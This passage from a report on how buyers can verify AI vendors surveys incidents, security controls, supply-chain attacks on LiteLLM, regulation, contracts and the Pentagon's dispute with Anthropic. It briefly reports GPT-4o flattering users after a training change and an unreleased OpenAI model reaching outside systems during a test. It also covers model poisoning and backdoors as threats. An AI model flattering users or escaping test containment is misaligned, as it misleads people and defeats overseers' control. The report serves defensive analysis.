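Vendors usually give a more precise date for fixing a problem than for discovering it, so for most cases the last column of the table shows the time until the vendor reversed the change. This is an upper bound on the time to detection.

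| Case | Cause | First detector | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | Routing error | Users | At most 30 days |
| Claude, stray characters | Wrong server setting | Not stated | At most 8 days |
| Claude, wrong tokens | Compiler bug | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | At most 9 days for Haiku 3.5 and 17 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Deliberate change of default | Users | At most 34 days |
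| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Software bug | Users | At most 15 days |
| Claude Code, word limits | New prompt instruction | Anthropic's broader tests, after user complaints | At most 4 days |
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | New training rewards | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About 3 days |
| Grok, February | Employee's prompt edit | Users | Not published |
| Grok, May | Unauthorised prompt edit | Users | Less than a day |
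| Grok, July | Old instructions restored by an update | Users | At most 16 hours |
| Fable 5, hidden limits | Deliberate safeguard | Readers of the system card | Hours |

People noticed obvious public misbehaviour within hours or days, while a slight decline in ordinary answers could go uncorrected for weeks. The table probably omits changes that affect only a few customers or that make answers worse in ways nobody recognises.

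These cases come from vendors that chose to disclose them, so they can't be used to estimate how often changes go undetected. Complaint counts wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because users' expectations rise over time. The cases also can't be used to rank vendors by reliability, because a vendor that publishes a detailed account of every fault can look worse than one that publishes nothing. Outsiders have to trust much of each vendor's explanation, including Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of high demand.

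## Vendors' accounts of access control and reported break-ins

Anyone who can write to a vendor's training data, weights or serving configuration can alter the system its customers use. An employee did this to Grok in February 2025 by changing its system prompt. Vendors discuss access control mostly as protection against theft, but it also limits who can tamper with a model.

SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy a model's weights without altering the original file, so its hash stays the same. Altering the weights does change the hash, but an intruder may do this without copying anything.

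The alteration can also be tiny. In Business Today, Pal, Rai and Nag describe a hypothetical system that flags suspicious nodules in chest scans at 200 hospitals, each handling about 2,000 scans a year. One configuration file sets the threshold for flagging. Anyone who raised it could cause missed cancers among about 400,000 scans a year without changing the model's weights.

### How the controls work

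Anthropic (2026) keeps a long list of security controls on its website. It first published the list in October 2024. It called the controls non-binding plans and said that many were already in place.

Several vendors apply least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. Researchers get tools that let them work with a model without direct access to its weights. Anyone who needs the weights gets temporary access after confirming the request on a hardware device, giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. A stolen password alone would therefore not be enough to reach the weights. Mandatory code review applies the same idea to the software that serves customers, but it fails if someone bypasses it, as happened at xAI in May 2025.

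Model weights are large, so limiting the speed of outgoing data makes them slower to steal. Anthropic said the stricter "ASL-3" protections it introduced in May 2025 included such limits on the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, a 140-gigabyte model would take about 39 hours to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. These limits do not protect against tampering, because a malicious system prompt is incoming data and only a few kilobytes long.

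Encrypted storage protects a model's weights if someone copies the disk, but it doesn't protect them while the model is running unless the host uses trusted hardware. Vendors therefore also isolate the machines that run models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI encrypts weights, restricts network access and uses isolated test environments for its more capable models.

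Logs help only if the people whose actions they record can't edit them. Anthropic's list includes a central store for security logs, automatic alerts when someone opens important files, and decoys such as fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one is much more likely to be correct than an alert about unusual but permitted work.

A vendor can separate training from release, so that the account that builds a model or program cannot also publish it. It can also check its suppliers, for example by scanning outside software before engineers can download it and requiring a record of each package's origin.

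### The RAND security levels

The usual scale for these defences comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a vendor could probably stop from stealing its weights. They identified 38 methods of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive worked on the report.

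| Level | Attackers the vendor should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the vendor is a top priority |

The highest level is extremely demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn it into requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

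The scale measures protection against theft, so it is an imperfect guide to integrity. A vendor could guard its weights very well and still let one engineer edit a system prompt without anyone else's approval.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its much stronger recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security of roughly SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. At that level, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. For automated research, Anthropic also recommends controls on insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive.

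Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that the older policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers, so the promise gives a buyer little assurance against a skilled and dishonest employee.

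The company's public roadmap deals with insiders more directly. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs that employees, outsiders or the models themselves have manipulated training. By July 2027, it aims to complete most of a list of improvements to the systems that store and train its models. It may revise these goals. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of one security research project from May to September, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. It also says it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

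OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties protections to how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing a model whose abilities reach the "high" threshold, and also during development if they reach the "critical" threshold. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company tightened permissions and network access across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. The changes were mainly meant to contain models, but tighter permissions also make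 it harder for an intruder to move around.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the RAND scale. It recommends security of about SL2 for models that could give significant help with a chemical or biological attack and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google says its adoption of such measures may depend on what other developers do.

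Outside checks of these arrangements are scarce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That part concerned what Anthropic's models might do, and METR did not test who could access the models' weights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside review of these reports, but it had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

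### Contractors with too much access

Some people misuse a vendor's systems with keys or accounts that the vendor treats as valid. A stolen API key usually lets a thief query a model at someone else's expense, but not change the model. A key that also controls fine-tuning, prompts or other keys is much more dangerous.

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The Next Web reports that they used it to try models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It says the contractors did not take model weights, reach customer data or enter its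 core networks.

Anthropic also found a larger failure on the same platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons and the logging of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted them, many inadequately. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 suspicious ones that it could not attribute to its own teams or to deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

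Anthropic was worried about weapons, but weak vetting is just as useful to a dishonest rater who wants to poison training data.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. This leaves the original unchanged, but the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

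In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and similar prompts. The same month, Google reported that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to make it reveal its reasoning. These figures come from the vendors and cover only the campaigns they noticed.

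Defences against copying can make a hosted model harder to audit, since hiding the model's reasoning also prevents tests such as B3IT from working. A customer that repeats similar prompts from several accounts to check for model substitution may also look like someone collecting training data.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a free program that companies place between their own software and the hosts of several models. It forwards requests and stores the keys for each host, so someone who controls it could read or rewrite what passes through. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week.

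On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, where they remained for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that the project ran during its builds. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could put the publishing credentials at risk. LiteLLM lists the shared environment among the main contributing factors.

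The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the computers of people who installed it. It did not get into the project's source code or the official Docker image, a ready-to-run package that used fixed versions of its components. The security company Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

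Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training data for AI developers, was one of the companies affected. It confirmed the incident to TechCrunch but declined to say whether the intruders had accessed customers' or contractors' data. An intruder with the right credentials at such a supplier might also be able to edit examples before the developer receives them.

LiteLLM then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed images, version labels that nobody could reassign, and a rule that only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises the project's own analysis, explains how an attacker got past these controls in October:

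1. On 27 May, the team accidentally published the master key to an experimental system. It noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter that system and found an access token belonging to an owner of the project's GitHub account. The token gave control of all its code repositories.
3. The attacker used this control to obtain similar tokens for two engineers.
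4. In the week of the attack, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that it could release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker started one with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The attacker then used a third account to delete records of the release, which made the investigation harder. The release was meant to require approval by two people, but one person held both of the tokens used to approve it.

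LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so customers who checked only the signature would have accepted it. Customers who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were paying customers who used the company's private registry. Checking the build record could also have exposed the fraud. Help Net Security notes that the record for the Docker image listed "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source, while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm".

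The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, but users downloaded it about 49,000 times. It searched for the keys that LiteLLM stores for model hosts, and within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach. The known aim was to steal credentials, but the malware could also load other programs, so the attacker might have been able to alter requests or answers.

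In November, LiteLLM switched from signing releases with a stored key to signing them with short-lived keys. This prevents theft of the signing key, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still use it to get a valid signature.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems, as part of a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, they then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

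The two companies differ on what was accessed. Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, including some about advanced models. Anthropic confirms access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the categories on Cathedral's list. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

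Anthropic also says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they revealed a weakness in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers.

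If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its models held. But the intruders were researchers who reported what they found. A hostile group could have used the messages and staff records to trick an employee who had more access.

In a similar case in July, researchers from Hacktron AI entered some of OpenAI's internal systems through flaws in its developer community and received a reward, Big Bang News reports.

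### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that one of its engineers had put it there about two days earlier. It fired the engineer, whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. The charge is attempting to intercept conversations, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

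AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. The company later added one, which filmed an engineer looking behind the television. Other cameras had recorded the engineer, who was not authorized to enter the room, near it about half a dozen times in September. The complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings.

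OpenAI says it has no indications that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. Staff used the room to discuss research and product plans, so the recorder mainly threatened the company's know-how. Encrypting the weights and limiting outgoing data would not have kept those conversations private. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for such know-how, because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

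## What guidance, law, surveys and contracts give a buyer

In May 2025, the NSA and five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published advice on protecting the data behind AI systems. It covers three risks: an unreliable data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It recommends ten steps:

1. Get data from reliable sources, and record its path in a signed ledger that accepts additions but no edits.
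2. Use hashes to check that data has not changed in storage or in transit.
3. Sign the original data, and have anyone who revises it sign the revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure, such as secure enclaves.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store it on devices that meet a US government standard for cryptography.
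8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details, where the computing cost allows.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The first three steps deal most directly with poisoning and tampering, and steps 6 to 9 mainly keep data secret. Whoever holds the training data has to carry out most of the ten steps, so a buyer can only ask whether the vendor has done them. None of the steps covers a host changing the model behind an endpoint.

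The agencies also say that buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a vendor that never noticed poisoned data could sign it honestly. A buyer would learn more by asking which filters the vendor used and how many planted test documents those filters caught.

Later guidance, such as that from ETSI and the G7, adds bills of materials. A buyer can use these to see what went into a model, but they go out of date when the vendor changes something without issuing a new one.

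### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which in the Act means attacks on pre-trained components. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must limit the risk that the system's outputs distort its later learning.

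Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The system must record events automatically, and organisations that use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, most buyers can get these protections only by contract, though medical devices already have their own rules.

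Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. They must keep technical documentation up to date, publish a summary of the training content, and give information to companies that build systems on the model, including the type and origin of the training data and how it was selected. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents and protect the model adequately against cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

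Article 25 will help companies that build a high-risk system on somebody else's model. It requires a written agreement in which the supplier sets out the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The company could use it to ask for notice of changes.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties, including publishing a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or theft.

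SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but the developer has to justify only material changes to its safety framework. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* therefore overstates the law when it describes SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer makes the first judgement. The report can be brief, covering matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, though large developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

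Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The law does not require developers to tell their customers.

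The two laws therefore reach few of the changes that vendors make without announcing them:

| Unannounced change | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | The developer must update its documentation. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if the change is substantial. | The developer must publish a report if the model is substantially modified. |
| Edited system prompt or filter | Covered if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or makes required documentation wrong | Probably not covered |
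| Heavier compression by an independent host | No general duty to tell customers | Not covered, because the law applies to frontier developers |
| Routing or server fault | Reportable if it causes a serious incident | Reportable if it causes a critical safety incident |
| Weights altered by an intruder | Reportable if it causes a serious incident | Reportable if someone dies or is injured |

Neither law would clearly have required Anthropic to tell customers about misrouted requests like those of August 2025. A host that charges for one model and secretly runs another might still breach its contract or ordinary consumer law, but the customer would first have to discover the substitution.

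### What vendors disclose and buyers check

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose but doesn't test whether the disclosures are true. Its December 2025 edition rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

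Good figures on how often buyers verify the models they buy are hard to find. The closest is a forecast by the research company Gartner, quoted in AI Central's newsletter article *Nothing Lasts Forever*, that 60 per cent of software engineering teams will use platforms for evaluating and monitoring AI by 2028, up from 18 per cent in 2025. A team can use such a platform without checking whether its vendor has changed the model, so the share of teams that checked in 2025 may be below 18 per cent.

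### Version and retirement policies

According to AI Central, Anthropic and OpenAI give customers different kinds of stability. Anthropic describes its pinned model names as frozen snapshots, so a request for Opus 4.8 never silently goes to a successor. It gives at least 60 days' notice before a model stops accepting requests. OpenAI's newer Sol, Terra and Luna names each refer to a level of capability, and OpenAI can change the model behind them. A customer who uses one of these names doesn't have to switch when a model retires, but the answers it receives may change when it has no reason to test them.

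An AI system can change even when the buyer pins the model name. The system fingerprints behind OpenAI's dated model names kept varying, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards without changing the model's name.

Pinned versions also don't last long. Anthropic released seven Opus models in about 15 months and retired Opus 4.1 after less than a year. AI Central cites research from May 2026 that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Retirements also affect buyers of finished products. In April, the data company Snowflake withdrew models from its AI platform because the original developers were retiring them.

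A new model version can also make a buyer's tests unusable. Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic's API has rejected requests that set the temperature to anything but the default. This rules out B3IT, which needs a temperature of 0.

### Contract terms that make checks possible

A contract can fill some of the gaps in the law, but only if it specifies what must stay the same. A pinned version should cover the system prompt, the filters, the level of compression and the default reasoning effort as well as the weights. All three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 were outside the weights, so a promise to keep only the weights fixed would not have covered them. The contract can exempt routine work, such as replacing a server, from notice so that the buyer doesn't receive too many notices to read.

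Notice of a change or retirement has to give the buyer enough time to test. Sixty days may be plenty for the energy supplier, whose staff can label complaints in an afternoon, but it is very little for a hospital like the one in Kopanitsa's study, where outcomes for one system took two to eight weeks to arrive. Urgent security fixes can't wait, so the contract can let the vendor make them first and explain them within a few days.

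Logs let the buyer and vendor find out later what happened. For each request, the buyer needs the time, an identifier for the configuration used, and a flag if a different model was used. The vendor should keep a dated record of configuration changes so that the buyer can compare those dates with the date its results changed. Buyers can also keep their own copies of prompts and answers.

An agreed test set lets both sides measure whether the model has got worse. The contract should specify the questions, the scoring, the number of repeats and the drop in accuracy that counts as a failure. A small test set can support only a loose accuracy guarantee. If the energy supplier compares two separate samples of 500 complaints, it has a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80 per cent to about 72.5 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It will often miss smaller falls unless it uses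 the same complaints both times and compares the answers to each one. The buyer should keep some questions secret so that the vendor can't tune the system to them. The buyer also needs explicit permission to test, because vendors look for repeated, coordinated prompts as a sign that someone is copying their model.

Many contracts require the vendor to report data breaches, but a fault that only makes answers worse would not trigger such a clause. The buyer can ask the vendor to also report any confirmed fault that affected the buyer's requests, with the dates and the share of requests affected. The period for giving notice should start when the vendor confirms the fault, since the vendor may need weeks to trace its cause.

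Finally, the buyer needs a right to leave without penalty if the system fails the agreed test or the vendor makes a change the buyer can't accept. Leaving takes time even for a large organisation, so a buyer can also ask for continued service and help during the move. When the US Department of War (the Pentagon) ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products in March 2026, it allowed up to 180 days, three times Anthropic's minimum notice for retiring a model. Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, so for them these points are mostly useful for choosing between vendors.

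The following table shows what a buyer could ask for in support of common assurances, and what each kind of evidence would leave uncertain.

| Vendor's assurance | Evidence that would support it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Our training data is clean." | A register of sources, signed hashes, and the share of planted test poison that the filters caught | Poison unlike the test examples |
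| "The model has no backdoor." | Results from named scanners, with their detection and false-alarm rates | Backdoors the scanners can't find |
| "This is the file we released." | A signature from the expected identity on the whole release | Anything that went wrong before signing |
| "We always serve the model you pay for." | Attestation that covers the weights, or activation fingerprints that an auditor with the weights checks | Prompts and filters outside the protected environment |
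| "Pinned versions never change." | A list of what the pin covers, a dated change log, and permission to run statistical tests | Changes too small or too rare for the tests |
| "No employee can alter the system alone." | Approval records for weights, prompts and filters, and an outside audit | Two dishonest employees, or one person with two people's credentials |
| "We monitor quality continuously." | Dated results from the live service, and the time taken to notice faults planted as a test | Problems the tests don't measure |
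| "We can't reach your copy." | Weights on machines the buyer controls, with no connection to the vendor | What the vendor puts in the next version |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US courts considered the last of these assurances in 2026, after the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026, the Department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those limits. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws.

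The evidence did not support an internal memo's argument that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic handed over a finished model, which it could not then access, change or shut down, and it could not see the Department's prompts. To update Claude, it had to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement, which the Department and outside cloud companies tested before approving. Few commercial customers have this much control.

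The government then changed its argument, telling the court that its real concern was that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. On 27 August, the court set aside one of the two designations. The law behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no reason to expect that of Anthropic. The judge noted that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

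On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade group that supported Anthropic, says the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On this reading, whether the law applies depends on what Anthropic does, and no bad motive is required.

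Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break, because examining each use of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

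The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Both can be true, since training may lead a model to refuse some requests while only the contract forbids others.

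Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop hostile actors, and that openly enforcing a contract is not manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, agreed that the law covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could apply to any developer that can push software updates or any online service that can cut off customers who don't pay.

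The majority was right that a vendor keeps some power over a buyer who needs new versions, even if it can't change the old one. Testing each version reduces the danger but can't rule out a backdoor. The same is true of any vendor that might replace Anthropic, so changing vendors transfers this power to a company the buyer may trust more. A buyer can also limit the harm from a bad update by controlling when it installs updates and keeping the previous version ready to run.

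The designation remains in force for Defense Department work but does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
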